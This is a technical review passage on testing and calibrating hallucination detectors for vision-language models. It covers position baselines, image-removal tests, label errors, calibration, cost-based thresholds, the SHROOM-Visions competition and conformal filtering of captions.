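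Uncertainty in the generator may help with unfamiliar subjects. Franchi and colleagues give the example of a model that has never learned what a particular politician looks like. It may draw a different face each time, and that variation would be a warning. But a generator that has learned a false pattern, such as a beam of light passing straight through glass, can repeat it in every picture. As with a wrong date in a caption, the remedy is to look up the fact or a reference image.

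## Testing whether a score detects hallucinations

Several of the scores described so far reach an AUROC above 0.8 on hallucinated objects, but a score can reach this level without depending on the image. At the same AUROC, a score's flags can also be mostly correct on one set of captions and mostly false alarms on another. A test should be able to detect both problems.

### Setting up the test

A test starts with units that people or a program have labelled right or wrong. Researchers then split the data by image, using one part to fit the detector and choose its settings, and the other for the final measurement. If they split by mention instead, the chairs in a kitchen photo could fall in the first part and the bowl in the second, and a trained detector might learn features of that photo rather than signs of error. Scores that need no training also need the split, because most have settings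 to choose, such as which layers SVAR sums over.

Small decisions about which mentions and tokens to score can change the results. Chen, Yang and colleagues count only the first mention of each object and score only the first token of its name. They also had to stop their program from finding "table" inside "tablecloth". Such details may be why papers disagree about the same scores. With LLaVA-1.5-7B and 5,000 COCO photos, GLSim's AUROC exceeded SVAR's by 0.09 in Park and Li's test but by only 0.02 in the test by Chen, Yang and colleagues. Researchers should therefore compare a new score with baselines run on the same mentions, not with figures copied from another paper.

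AUROC should be read alongside AUPRC, which depends on how rare errors are. To compute AUPRC, a program sorts the units from the highest score to the lowest and works down the list. At each error, it records the share of units so far that are errors, and AUPRC is essentially the average of these shares. In the kitchen caption, CHAIR counts four objects, and only the bowl is invented. If the bowl has the second-highest score, AUROC is 0.67, because the bowl outranks two of the three real objects. AUPRC is 0.5, because one of the first two objects on the list is an error.

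### What the error rate changes

Suppose 1,000 object mentions include 200 errors. A detector catches 70% of the errors but also flags 20% of the correct mentions. It raises 140 correct flags and 0.2 × 800 = 160 false ones, so 140 / 300 = 47% of its flags are right. If only 50 of the 1,000 mentions were errors, that share would fall to 16%.

Accuracy is misleading when most mentions are correct. With 200 errors among 1,000 mentions, this detector flags 140 of the errors and leaves 640 correct mentions unflagged, so its accuracy is 78%. A program that never flags anything gets 80%. On the COCO captions that Zohrabi and colleagues used, calling every object correct gives an accuracy of over 84%.

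A random score has an AUPRC equal to the error rate, so an AUPRC means little unless that rate is also reported. In the Princeton results, NLL's average AUROC fell from 0.70 on COCO to 0.64 on Objects365, while its AUPRC rose from 0.41 to 0.53. NLL hadn't improved, but the share of hallucinated mentions had risen from 21% to 39%, which makes a high AUPRC easier to reach.

### A word's position as a detector

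In October 2026, Chen, Yang and colleagues at Princeton tested seven scores against a baseline that uses only a word's position in the caption, so the fiftieth token gets a higher score than the tenth. A second version divides the position by the caption's length, so it can be computed only once the caption is finished.

"Detecting Multimodal Hallucinations with Fine-Grained Uncertainty Estimates" tests six open-weight VLMs on 5,000 COCO photos. The models are two LLaVA-1.5 models, InstructBLIP, Qwen3-VL, InternVL2 and Gemma 4, each with at most 13 billion parameters. The paper repeats the test on Objects365 with the same models, and on COCO with the newer Qwen3.5-9B and InternVL3.5-8B. The table gives averages over the models.

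| Score | AUROC, COCO | AUPRC, COCO | AUROC, Objects365 | AUROC, two newer VLMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.500 | 0.214 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| NLL | 0.703 | 0.410 | 0.639 | 0.676 |
| Token entropy | 0.719 | 0.422 | 0.644 | 0.699 |
| Contextual Lens | 0.732 | 0.434 | 0.618 | 0.675 |
| Internal Confidence | 0.762 | 0.481 | 0.669 | 0.685 |
| GLSim | 0.795 | 0.493 | 0.714 | 0.772 |
| PAS | 0.812 | 0.487 | 0.686 | 0.787 |
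| SVAR | 0.813 | 0.504 | 0.701 | 0.781 |
| Position | 0.797 | 0.455 | 0.660 | 0.773 |
| Position / caption length | 0.805 | 0.490 | 0.665 | 0.778 |

On COCO, a word's position in the caption has a higher AUROC than five of the seven scores and is within 0.02 of the best. With LLaVA-1.5-13B, dividing position by caption length gives an AUROC of 0.846, higher than any of the seven. This is probably because VLMs tend to mention large, obvious objects first and small ones, which are harder to identify, later. Later words can also follow from earlier text. For example, mentioning a table and chairs can lead a model to mention a bowl.

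Some internal signals beat position on individual models and datasets, though the averages don't show this. With Qwen3-VL, SVAR reached 0.79 on COCO against 0.74 for the better version of position, and 0.72 against 0.57 on Objects365. With Gemma 4, GLSim beat position by 0.08 on COCO. But GLSim did worse than NLL with Qwen3-VL, so a score that works on one VLM may fail on another.

These failures seem to come from how the models represent images and words, not from the style of the captions. When one VLM wrote the caption and another scored it, GLSim did worst whenever Qwen3-VL was the scorer, regardless of which model wrote the caption. Contextual Lens did worst when Gemma 4 was the scorer.

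Zohrabi and colleagues found independent evidence that an object's position in a caption can make such comparisons misleading. Averaged over whole captions, LLaVA-1.5-7B attended more to the image when generating correct objects than when generating hallucinated ones. But when objects at the same position were compared, it attended as much or more for the hallucinated ones at most positions.

An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose correct words have an average attention of 0.30 early in captions and 0.10 late, while hallucinated words have 0.32 and 0.12. If 80% of correct words come early but 80% of hallucinated words come late, the overall averages are

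correct: 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.26

hallucinated: 0.2 × 0.32 + 0.8 × 0.12 = 0.16

When both parts of the caption are combined, higher attention appears to indicate correctness, even though correct words receive less attention than incorrect ones within each part. This reversal is Simpson's paradox. Repetition has a similar effect because captions repeat real objects more often, and later mentions receive less attention. When Zohrabi and colleagues compared only first mentions at the same position, the difference between real and hallucinated objects largely disappeared.

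### What the scores respond to

A score that correlates with position might still depend on the image, so Chen, Yang and colleagues changed the caption, the image and the prompt in turn.

The first test deleted every complete sentence before the one that mentions the object, which moves the object earlier but also removes context. A parallel test replaced those sentences with text of similar length that would suit any picture, such as "The overall composition of the image is quite balanced." This removes most of the context but barely changes the object's position. If deletion lowers a score by 1.0 and replacement lowers it by 0.07, position accounts for about 93% of the drop.

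With LLaVA-1.5-13B, position accounted for about 20% of the drop for Contextual Lens, 67% for GLSim, 93% for SVAR and 98% for PAS. The PAS figure is high partly because deletion leaves fewer earlier words to add up. Internal Confidence didn't follow this pattern, because it uses only the image patches. NLL and entropy stayed the same or rose, probably because a word is harder to predict without the preceding text. The direct effect of position was smaller for Qwen3-VL, InternVL2 and Gemma 4.

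The image test replaces the photo with a plain grey picture but keeps the caption and its labels. A score that relies on the image should then do no better than chance. NLL, entropy and Internal Confidence fell to chance or below, and Contextual Lens and GLSim fell to just above it. SVAR and PAS hardly changed with LLaVA-1.5-13B, so they could rank the objects in a caption almost as well without the photo. But SVAR did depend on the image with Qwen3-VL and Gemma 4, as did PAS with InternVL2. Newer models don't always make a score more dependent on the image, since SVAR changed less with Qwen3.5-9B than with Qwen3-VL.

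If a score detects hallucinations no better than chance when the image is removed, it depends on the image. This doesn't show that the score uses the image well, because a badly designed score could also fall to chance.

The researchers also used the grey picture to divide the hallucinations into two groups. They called an error language-based if the VLM still predicted the same invented object at that point in the caption, and image-sensitive if the prediction changed. The invented bowl would be language-based if the words "a wooden table with two chairs and a" were enough to produce it.

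With LLaVA-1.5-13B, all five internal signals detected language-based errors better than NLL and entropy, which are computed from output probabilities, by 0.12 to 0.24 in AUPRC. On image-sensitive errors, NLL and entropy matched the best internal signal and beat some of the others by up to 0.11. With Qwen3-VL and InternVL2, they beat all five internal signals.

Part of this contrast probably comes from how the groups are defined. A word that the VLM still predicts without a photo is likely given the text, so it tends to have low NLL. This makes language-based errors harder to detect from output probabilities. The image-sensitive group is also mixed, because language can contribute to errors that the image influences. Even so, the strong results on image-sensitive errors are encouraging, since perception caused most of the failures that Kelly and colleagues found in recent VLMs.

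The last test changed the order in which captions mentioned objects. Chen, Yang and colleagues prompted the VLMs to describe the smallest or least obvious things first, as a tool for blind users might, and hallucinations came earlier. To keep the comparison fair, they looked only at objects that appeared in both the usual caption and the new one. With LLaVA-1.5-13B, SVAR and PAS dropped to near chance, behind Internal Confidence, Contextual Lens and GLSim. The drop was smaller with the three newer models. Asking for the most obvious objects first left the original results intact, so ordinary variations in wording would not have exposed the problem.

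### Combining the scores

The scores make different mistakes, so a combination may do better than any one of them. Chen, Yang and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a simple classifier that gives each score a weight and turns the weighted sum into a probability. They used 5,000 images from COCO's training set for training and 5,000 from its validation set for testing. They started with position alone, then added the scores in groups, beginning with those that depend most on position. The table shows the results for LLaVA-1.5-13B, where chance is 0.23.

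| Scores in the classifier | AUPRC |
|---|---|
| Position | 0.51 |
| + SVAR and PAS | 0.53 |
| + Contextual Lens and GLSim | 0.61 |
| + Internal Confidence | 0.66 |
| + NLL and token entropy | 0.71 |

AUROC rose by 0.06, to 0.89. SVAR and PAS added little beyond position, although they are among the best scores when used alone. NLL and entropy rank lowest alone, yet adding them to a classifier that already used all the other scores raised AUPRC by 0.05.

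The total gain of 0.20 would fall to 0.15 with a stricter baseline. The starting value of 0.51 matches the AUPRC of plain position, but position divided by caption length reaches 0.56 for this VLM without any training.

Output probabilities therefore look less useful when scores are ranked separately than when they are combined in one detector. They rank objects poorly overall, but they respond to the image, do well on image-sensitive errors and can contribute information that internal signals lack. Their contribution was clear for both LLaVA models and smaller for Qwen3-VL and Gemma 4. For Qwen3.5-9B and InternVL3.5-8B, adding Internal Confidence, NLL and entropy to the other scores barely improved detection. The full combination did best on all six main VLMs, so it seems sensible to include output probabilities where they are available, but the gain for LLaVA shouldn't be taken as typical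 of newer models.

All of this evidence is about invented objects in captions written by fairly small open-weight models. Position is unlikely to help with a one-word answer, and there is no equivalent test for wrong colours or counts.

### Image, text or the match between them

Uncertainty can come from a blurred photo, a vague question or a mismatch between photo and question. If someone asks "What colour is the chair?" about a kitchen with one red chair and one blue one, the photo and the question are each clear on their own, but the question could mean either chair. *VLM-UQBench*, a benchmark first published in February 2026, tests whether scores react to each of these sources.

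The core of the benchmark is a set of VizWiz questions about photos taken by blind people. Crowd workers had already recorded why answers to each question might differ. These reasons were used to sort the questions into image, text and cross-modal uncertainty groups, plus a clean group, and experts removed unclear cases. Each group has 150 items except the cross-modal one, which has 122. Nine VLMs answered the questions, including three from Google's Gemini family.

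Semantic entropy detected text uncertainty best on most of the models. Cross-modal uncertainty was the hardest to detect on eight of the nine. For example, with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the trained detector BICR had an AUROC of 0.90 for image uncertainty and 0.89 for text, but 0.54 for cross-modal. These figures come from comparing each group with the clean items, so they don't show whether a score could distinguish a blurred photo from a vague question. A user would need to know which was the problem to decide whether to retake the photo or rephrase the question.

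Here too, a trivial baseline does surprisingly well. Answer length alone separated bad images from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.87 for Gemma 4 12B and 0.78 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 0.77 and 0.67 for semantic entropy. Gemma declined to answer 71% of questions about bad images and Gemini declined 46%, and refusals tend to differ in length from ordinary answers. After a correction for length, the best score based on repeated sampling reached an AUROC of 0.67 for Gemma and only 0.51 for Gemini. But for InternVL3.5-8B, length did no better than chance, and the best corrected score reached 0.85.

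*VLM-UQBench* also alters clean inputs, for example by adding noise to the photo or making the question ambiguous, and checks whether uncertainty rises. The uncertainty reflection rate is the share of items for which it rises. For three sampling-based scores, this rate exceeded the level expected from random variation in 117 of 168 tests with altered images, 61 of 120 with altered text and 16 of 40 with cross-modal changes. The cross-modal figure may be low partly because the alterations were weak, since GPT-4o rewrote the questions and nobody checked that the new versions were ambiguous. Uncertainty did respond in a separate test with computer-drawn shapes, where the ambiguity was certain.

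A rise in uncertainty is most useful if it accompanies errors. The benchmark measures this link with the hallucination consistency coefficient, the correlation between the change in the uncertainty score and whether the alteration turned a correct answer into a wrong one. The coefficient was significantly positive in only 693 of 1,902 test settings, or 36%. However, 597 of the settings contained fewer than ten new errors, which left little chance of detecting a link.

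AUROC does not require testing each setting for significance, and its results are similar. The change in uncertainty separated new errors from other cases with a median AUROC of 0.60. The uncertainty of the altered input alone reached 0.69. A detector that receives only one version of an image would use the second measure, so the result is weak but somewhat better than the correlations suggest.

*VLM-UQBench* scores whole answers and tests hallucination on simple drawn scenes, so it offers no direct evidence about which word or claim in a caption is wrong. It does show that a score can detect a difficult input without detecting the errors that input causes.

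### Confidently wrong answers

A detector can have a good AUROC and still miss a whole group of errors. Suppose a score ranks 70% of errors above every correct unit but ranks the other 30% no better than chance. Its AUROC is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85. If the missed errors are the confident ones, such as the bowl, a test should include separate results for them.

Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, looked for errors of this kind in six open-weight VLMs. A program blurs the part of the image that a question is about and measures how much the model's next-token probabilities change. If p is the distribution with the original image and q the distribution with the blurred one, the visual sensitivity index is

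VSI = Σᵥ p(v) log [p(v) / q(v)]

The VSI is 0 if the blur changes nothing. It was below 0.05 for 40% to 97% of questions, depending on the model and the benchmark.

Zhang then took the 20% of questions with the lowest VSI for each model and divided the answers by correctness and confidence. On HallusionBench, typically 25% to 30% of these answers were wrong and had confidence above the model's median. The share was lower on the other two benchmarks and lowest on POPE. In some cases, three VLMs answered the same question incorrectly with more than 99% confidence, and blurring barely changed the probabilities.

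Insensitivity to the image is still a poor detector by itself. On these three benchmarks, the AUROC of VSI was usually between 0.45 and 0.60, and the model's ordinary confidence was the best signal for 10 of the 18 pairs of model and benchmark. Combined scores that included VSI or the model's stated confidence were best for most of the rest. VSI reached 0.87 on science questions with Qwen2.5-VL-32B, but that result is based on only 46 questions.

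Zhang also trained a simple classifier on the output of each model's image encoder. It distinguished blurred images from clear ones with 72% to 79% accuracy, even for questions where blurring changed only 2% to 11% of the answers. Zhang concludes that the encoder registers the evidence but the language model doesn't use it. However, detecting blur is easier than identifying what the blur hid, so the encoder's output may lack the detail the question requires.

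In a manual review of 1,000 samples, *VL-Calibration* (2026) found that most wrong answers with high confidence came from visual hallucination, where the model described something absent or misread what was there. However, the paper counted any confidence above 0.40 as high. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) found that the confidence a VLM states in words often barely changes when the researchers replace its description of the image, its reasoning or its answer.

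Tests on text-only models suggest how many errors repeated sampling can miss. In *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), the sampled answers all had the same meaning, and therefore zero semantic entropy, for 39% to 99% of hallucinated queries, depending on the dataset. On six of seven datasets, these hallucinations typically had higher token uncertainty than correct answers, so token probabilities helped detect some of them. But 21% to 56% of these hallucinations had token uncertainty below the median for correct answers, compared with the roughly 50% expected from a random score.

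Models can make confident errors even when they have the relevant knowledge. In *HACK* (2025), which also tested text-only models, 9% to 43% of the hallucinations on such questions had high certainty, depending on the model, the prompt and the certainty measure.

### Errors in the labels

Some answers that look like confident errors are correct but mislabeled. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) collected stated confidence from question-answering agents built on models from six AI labs. Of 167 wrong answers, 120 (72%) had a stated confidence of at least 80 out of 100. A provisional recheck of the labels reduced the number of wrong answers, and the share with confidence that high fell to about 50%.

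Image benchmarks have the same problem. For *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) had two people recheck the 500 COCO images behind the POPE questions. Where the benchmark's answer was "yes", 9.3% of the labels were wrong and another 13.8% were ambiguous. Where it was "no", 1.7% were wrong and 4.3% were ambiguous. A typical mistake was a scooter labeled "motorcycle". If a detector correctly flagged "motorcycle" in a caption of that photo, the flag would be counted as a false alarm.

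The corrections changed the ranking of models. InternVL2.5-26B fell from first to tenth of 17 on average F1. When the absent objects were chosen at random, its count of wrong "yes" answers rose from 60 to 111, because the original labels had marked many such answers as correct.

Wrong labels distort an evaluation more when real errors are rare. *DASH* (2025) reexamined cases in which VLMs had supposedly seen absent objects on POPE. The object was present in 25.5% of them and ambiguous in 22.6%, so only about half were clear errors.

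Suppose 50 of 1,000 mentions are wrong, and the labels also mark 2% of the correct ones as errors. That adds 19 false errors to the 50 real ones. A perfect detector would find all 50, but it would have no reason to rank the 19 above other correct mentions. Its measured AUROC would be about

(50 × 1 + 19 × 0.5) / 69 = 0.86

With 200 real errors and the same mistake rate, it would be 0.96.

Label noise can also favour one method over another. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) flipped labels at random in a text-only test, which made detectors look worse than they were because many of the flips fell on easy cases. But a detector trained on a script's labels can be marked correct for repeating the script's mistakes. In *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), detectors for text-only models often scored much lower when a language model judged the answers than when the labels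 came from word overlap with a reference answer. The two sets of AUROCs correlated at only 0.55 for one model.

Language models often judge answers better than word matching does, but a high rate of agreement with experts can be misleading. In *HALP* (2026), GPT-4's labels for VLM answers matched the consensus of three experts on 97% of 200 examples. That is reassuring where a fifth of the answers are hallucinated, but in several of the paper's application areas, only 6% to 7% were labelled as hallucinated. If the judge wrongly marked 3% of all answers in those areas as hallucinated, nearly half of the labelled hallucinations would be false.

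The main Princeton findings seem to hold despite this problem. Chen, Yang and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 remove words that didn't refer to objects in the picture, such as "phone" in "phone number". This excluded 10% to 15% of the mentions for the three newer of the six main VLMs, but it didn't change how the scores compared or how changes in position and image affected them. Claude saw only the text, so this check couldn't correct for objects missing from COCO's annotations.

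### Checks for a new score

A new score for parts of an output should pass these checks before anyone relies on it:

- **Labels:** People have rechecked a sample of the labels, including the apparent errors with the lowest uncertainty.
- **Separate images:** No image used for fitting or choosing settings appears in the test.
- **Error rate:** The results give the share of wrong units, AUROC, AUPRC with errors as the positive class, and the share of flags that are right at a stated cut-off.
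- **Trivial baselines:** The score beats position, position divided by caption length, and answer length where it applies. It also works among words at similar positions.
- **Use of the image:** Performance falls towards chance when a blank picture replaces the photo and the text stays the same.
- **Order:** The score still works when the prompt puts small or unusual things first.
- **Confident errors:** It finds some of the errors to which the model gave a high probability, such as above 0.9.
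- **Added value:** It improves a classifier that already contains position, token entropy and a grounding score.
- **Other models and data:** The results hold on several recent VLMs and a second dataset, with tests on counts, attributes and relations if the score is meant to cover them.

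## Turning scores into probabilities and thresholds

A score can pass all these tests and still leave a reader unsure what to do about a claim that scores 0.8. AUROC and AUPRC depend only on the order of the units, so dividing every score by ten doesn't change them. The order is enough for an editor who has time to check exactly twenty claims, but it doesn't show whether the twentieth is worth checking or whether a caption is safe to publish unchecked.

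Different types of scores aren't directly comparable either. Suppose "bowl" in the kitchen caption has an NLL of 0.92, and three of ten repeated answers deny that there are two chairs, giving that claim a score of 0.3. These scores measure different things, so they don't show which claim is more likely to be wrong. To compare the claims, a program has to convert both scores into probabilities of error.

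### Calibration

Probabilities are calibrated if they match observed frequencies, so that 30% of the claims with a probability of 0.3 turn out to be wrong. In this invented example, a detector has scored 1,000 object mentions and people have labelled them:

| Raw score | Mentions | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 500 | 10 | 2% |
| 0.4 | 200 | 12 | 6% |
| 0.6 | 200 | 28 | 14% |
| 0.8 | 100 | 30 | 30% |

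The score ranks fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.78, but a raw score of 0.8 corresponds to an error rate of only 30%. Expected calibration error (ECE) averages such gaps over groups of units with similar scores:

ECE = Σ(groups) (n / N) × |mean score − error rate|

where n is the number of units in the group and N is the total. Here it is 0.5 × 0.18 + 0.2 × 0.34 + 0.2 × 0.46 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.30. The Brier score instead compares each prediction pᵢ with the outcome yᵢ, which is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct unit:

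Brier = (1/N) Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower is better for both, but a low ECE is easy to get. Since 8% of the mentions are wrong, a program that gives every mention a 0.08 probability of being wrong is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help find the errors.

| Prediction | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.173 |
| 0.08 for every mention | 0.50 | 0 | 0.074 |
| Error rate of the mention's group | 0.78 | 0 | 0.066 |

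The Brier score is better for the useful prediction than for the constant one, but only slightly, because errors are rare, so it is best to report AUROC alongside both measures.

Temperature scaling is the simplest correction. For a score p between 0 and 1, it computes z = ln(p / (1 − p)), divides z by a temperature T, and converts the result back into a probability:

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T))

A program chooses the T that makes the labels of a held-out set most likely. A T above 1 pulls probabilities towards 0.5, which helps if a model is overconfident in both directions. But no value of T can move 0.8 below 0.5, so temperature scaling can't correct the scores in the table above. Platt scaling replaces z/T with az + b, and b can shift all the scores down. With a = 1.1 and b = −2.35, the four raw scores become 2%, 6%, 13% and 30%.

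Isotonic regression assumes only that the error rate never falls as the score rises, so it also works for scores such as NLL that aren't between 0 and 1. It sorts the units by score and merges neighbouring groups when the higher-scoring group has the lower error rate. For example, two equally large groups with error rates of 9% and then 5% would both get 7%. It needs more labelled data than the other two methods because it estimates each group's error rate only from the units in that group.

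If the raw score rates an invented bowl as less likely to be an error than a real cat, none of these methods can reverse that order. They also cannot separate tied scores. In Seifi and colleagues' tests, for example, the VLMs stated maximum confidence in most of their replies, so those replies would stay tied. Good calibration overall can also hide differences between kinds of claims. Suppose that half the mentions with a predicted error probability of 0.3 are objects with a 10% error rate, and half are counts with a 50% error rate. The prediction matches the average error rate of 30%, but it is too high for objects and too low for counts.

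### Choosing a threshold from the costs

With calibrated probabilities, the threshold follows from the cost of a missed error, M, and the cost of a false alarm, F. Flagging a claim is worthwhile if p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which means

p > F / (F + M)

If a missed error costs nine times as much as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 9) = 0.10. For the 1,000 mentions above, that means flagging those with raw scores of 0.6 and 0.8:

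| Raw scores to flag | Missed errors | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 0 | 720 |
| 0.8 | 50 | 70 | 520 |
| 0.6 and above | 22 | 242 | 440 |
| 0.4 and above | 10 | 430 | 520 |
| All | 0 | 920 | 920 |

Applying the threshold of 0.10 to the raw scores would flag every mention, which is worse than having no detector. Whether the detector is worth using also depends on how bad a missed error is compared with a false alarm. If they are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5 and nothing is flagged, because even the riskiest group is 70% correct. If a missed error is 99 times as bad, as it might be in an X-ray report, the threshold is 0.01 and a person should check everything. This detector changes what a reader should do only if a missed error is between about 2.3 and 49 times as bad as a false alarm.

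### SHROOM-Visions

In 2026, the public competition SHROOM-Visions tested whether detectors could find the wrong words in an answer and assign them sensible confidence levels. It drew 623 submissions from 27 teams (Vázquez, Li and colleagues, *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026*, 2026). Each system received an image, a prompt and an answer, and had to estimate the probability that each character of the answer belonged to a hallucination and name the type of error. *Sckwoky at SHROOM-Visions* (2026), a paper by one of the teams, gives the example of an answer that mentions "five apples and a banana" when the image shows three apples. Here "five" is a miscount and "a banana" is an invention.

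The dataset has 20,000 answers in English, French, Italian and Chinese. Five open-weight VLMs generated 18,400 of them. People wrote the other 1,600, which contain deliberate errors and are all in the test set. According to *SKstars at SHROOM* (2026), a character's target value is 0.33, 0.67 or 1, depending on whether one, two or three annotators marked it.

The organisers score location by IoU, the overlap measure from MHALO, calculated over characters. A character counts as an error if at least one annotator marked it, and the system counts as having marked it if it assigned any probability above zero. They score confidence by the Spearman correlation between the system's probabilities and the target values, which compares only their order. If the annotators marked no errors in an answer, a system that also marks none scores 1.

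| Language | Best correlation | Best IoU | IoU for marking nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.554 | 0.486 | 0.155 |
| French | 0.586 | 0.514 | 0.168 |
| Italian | 0.563 | 0.490 | 0.163 |
| Chinese | 0.608 | 0.534 | 0.255 |

The TÜRKSAT team led in English and had the best IoU in Italian, and the vroom-vroom team had the other top scores. TÜRKSAT combined the judgements of several VLMs and trained smaller models to imitate them, while vroom-vroom fine-tuned VLMs to write marks and confidence labels directly into the answer. The ranking is uncertain. When Vázquez and colleagues resampled the English test set, TÜRKSAT's place ranged from first to tenth.

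The scores also depend heavily on who wrote the answers. On human-written English answers, TÜRKSAT's IoU was 0.551, compared with 0.013 for marking nothing. On randomly chosen VLM answers, which are closer to the answers a detector would process in practice, TÜRKSAT's IoU was 0.444, compared with 0.296 for marking nothing.

The correlation doesn't test calibration, because it would stay the same if a system divided all its probabilities by ten. The targets also measure agreement between annotators. If only one annotator in three marks a word, the error may be minor or its boundary debatable, so a target of 0.33 doesn't necessarily mean a 33% chance of error.

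### SpanCalib-VLM

One entry tried to get location and confidence from separate models. In *SpanCalib-VLM*, Abebe and Moslem (2026) combine a sequence tagger, which gives each token of a finished answer a probability, with a generative VLM, which writes out a list of suspicious spans. The tagger joins a language model to an image encoder. Abebe and Moslem trained it to predict the share of annotators who marked each token, because they consider temperature and Platt scaling too uniform to capture differences between tokens. The fused score of a character is

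0.55 × tagger's probability + 0.45 × VLM's mark

where the mark is 1 inside a span on the VLM's list and 0 elsewhere. If the tagger gives both "cat" and "bowl" 0.30 and the VLM lists only the bowl, the cat scores 0.165 and the bowl 0.615.

The table shows results on 379 English validation answers, which Abebe and Moslem also used to choose the weights and the threshold.

| System | Correlation | IoU | IoU on answers with errors |
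|---|---|---|---|
| Tagger | 0.369 | 0.326 | 0.155 |
| Generative VLM | 0.285 | 0.375 | 0.182 |
| Both | 0.413 | 0.391 | 0.196 |

The fusion beat the better single model by 0.044 in correlation and 0.016 in IoU. Training on annotator agreement mattered more, since the correlation fell to 0.318 without it. Removing the tagger's image encoder left the correlation at 0.413 and lowered IoU only to 0.388, so the tagger seems to rely mainly on the wording.

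On the hidden English test set, the correlation fell to 0.321 and IoU to 0.255, which put the system in twentieth place. Abebe and Moslem attribute the drop to thresholds being hard to transfer to new data, but much of it probably comes from the test set's smaller share of error-free answers. The validation figures imply that about 27% of validation answers had no errors, compared with 15.5% of test answers. If the system did as well as in validation on answers with errors and on answers without them, that change alone would lower IoU to about 0.31. On randomly chosen VLM answers in English, the system scored 0.311, barely above the 0.296 for marking nothing.

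The fused score isn't a probability of error either, because a mark from the VLM adds 0.45 even when the tagger's error probability for the word is near zero. Abebe and Moslem report that thresholds from 0.25 to 0.40 all gave the same IoU, but that a threshold of 0.50 cut IoU from 0.196 to 0.065 on answers with errors. By the formula, a character marked by the VLM passes 0.50 only if its tagger score is above 0.09, so the tagger must have scored most of the VLM's correct marks below that. Isotonic regression on a separate set of answers could turn the fused score into a probability, and ECE and the Brier score would show whether it had worked.

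### Removing claims with a guarantee

A publisher may care less about the probability for each claim than about how many captions contain an error at all. Conformal prediction chooses a threshold that limits this number, and it works with any score, calibrated or not. Li, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Statistical Factuality Guarantee for Large Vision-Language Models*, apply it to claims about images. Their system, ConfLVLM, uses scores that are higher for better-supported claims:

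1. A VLM answers prompts about n held-out images. A program splits the answers into claims, labels each claim true or false, and scores it.
2. For each answer, the program finds the lowest threshold that removes every false claim. This is the score of its best-supported false claim, since only claims above the threshold stay.
3. It sorts these n thresholds and takes the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the permitted error rate.
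4. In every new answer, it keeps only the claims that score above this threshold.

With 99 calibration answers and α = 0.10, the position is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the program takes the 90th smallest threshold. If a new answer resembles the other 99, the threshold it would need is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The chosen threshold therefore has at least a 90% chance of removing all the new answer's false claims.

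The n + 1 in the conformal rule matters when labelled data is scarce. In a text-only test with 25 calibration examples and a 90% target, *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) found that an ordinary quantile achieved 85% and the conformal rule achieved 92%.

A threshold can also remove true claims. Suppose the kitchen caption's claims score 0.95 for the cat, 0.90 for the table, 0.80 for the bowl and 0.70 for the chairs. Removing the bowl requires a threshold of 0.80, which removes the chairs too.

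### How many true claims survive

Li and colleagues tested ConfLVLM on 500 COCO photos, using 400 for calibration and 100 for testing in each of 50 random splits. GPT-4o labelled the claims, and CLIP scored how well each one matched the image. The table shows the results for α = 0.10. The last column is an estimate from their other numbers, because they don't report how many true claims remained.

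| VLM | Answers with an error, before | After | False claims removed | True claims kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 87.8% | 10.2% | 95.3% | about 10% |
| Phi-3.5-vision | 85.0% | 9.4% | 94.5% | about 7% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision | 79.3% | 10.5% | 93.6% | about 7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 49.3% | 9.7% | 85.0% | about 16% |

For LLaVA, Li and colleagues' results for removing claims at random imply that about 33 of every 100 claims were false. ConfLVLM removed 95.3% of the false claims, or about 31, but only 34% of everything it removed was false. It must therefore have removed about 92 claims, 60 of them true, which leaves 7 of the 67 true ones. These estimates could be off by a few points, but the filter clearly met its target by deleting nearly everything.

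When a score separates true claims from false ones better, a threshold on it discards fewer true claims. In *IntroConformal*, Atabuzzaman, Alexander and Thomas (2026) found that CLIP's AUROC for single claims was 0.63 with LLaVA and only 0.51 to 0.52 with four other VLMs. Replacing CLIP's score with each claim's P(true) raised AUROC to between 0.70 and 0.82.

| VLM | Answers left empty, CLIP | Answers left empty, P(true) | Removed claims that were false, CLIP | Removed claims that were false, P(true) |
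|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 57% | 25% | 34% | 41% |
| Phi-3.5-vision | 65% | 23% | 25% | 30% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision | 51% | 13% | 16% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 42% | 0% | 14% | 19% |
| Qwen3-VL | 30% | 0% | 8% | 12% |

By the same estimate, P(true) kept about a third of LLaVA's true claims instead of a tenth. But 88% of the claims it removed from Qwen3-VL's answers were true, partly because Qwen3-VL makes fewer false claims.

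Atabuzzaman and colleagues instead guarantee a limit on the average share of false claims among those that remain, so an answer can keep one false claim among many true ones. They aimed for 10%, but a correction for testing thousands of possible thresholds raised the guaranteed limit to 17%. The measured share with P(true) was between 4% and 7% on these photos, which suggests the filter removed more claims than it had to.

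Under both guarantees, an empty answer counts as error-free. In text-only tests, *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that strict targets often produced empty or uninformative answers. It recommends reporting the share of answers that keep at least one claim. Li and colleagues let users tolerate minor errors, which keeps more of the text. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) proposes drawing a new answer from a high-confidence region instead of cutting claims from a finished answer. It warns that asking a language model to smooth the text after claims are cut can introduce new false claims.

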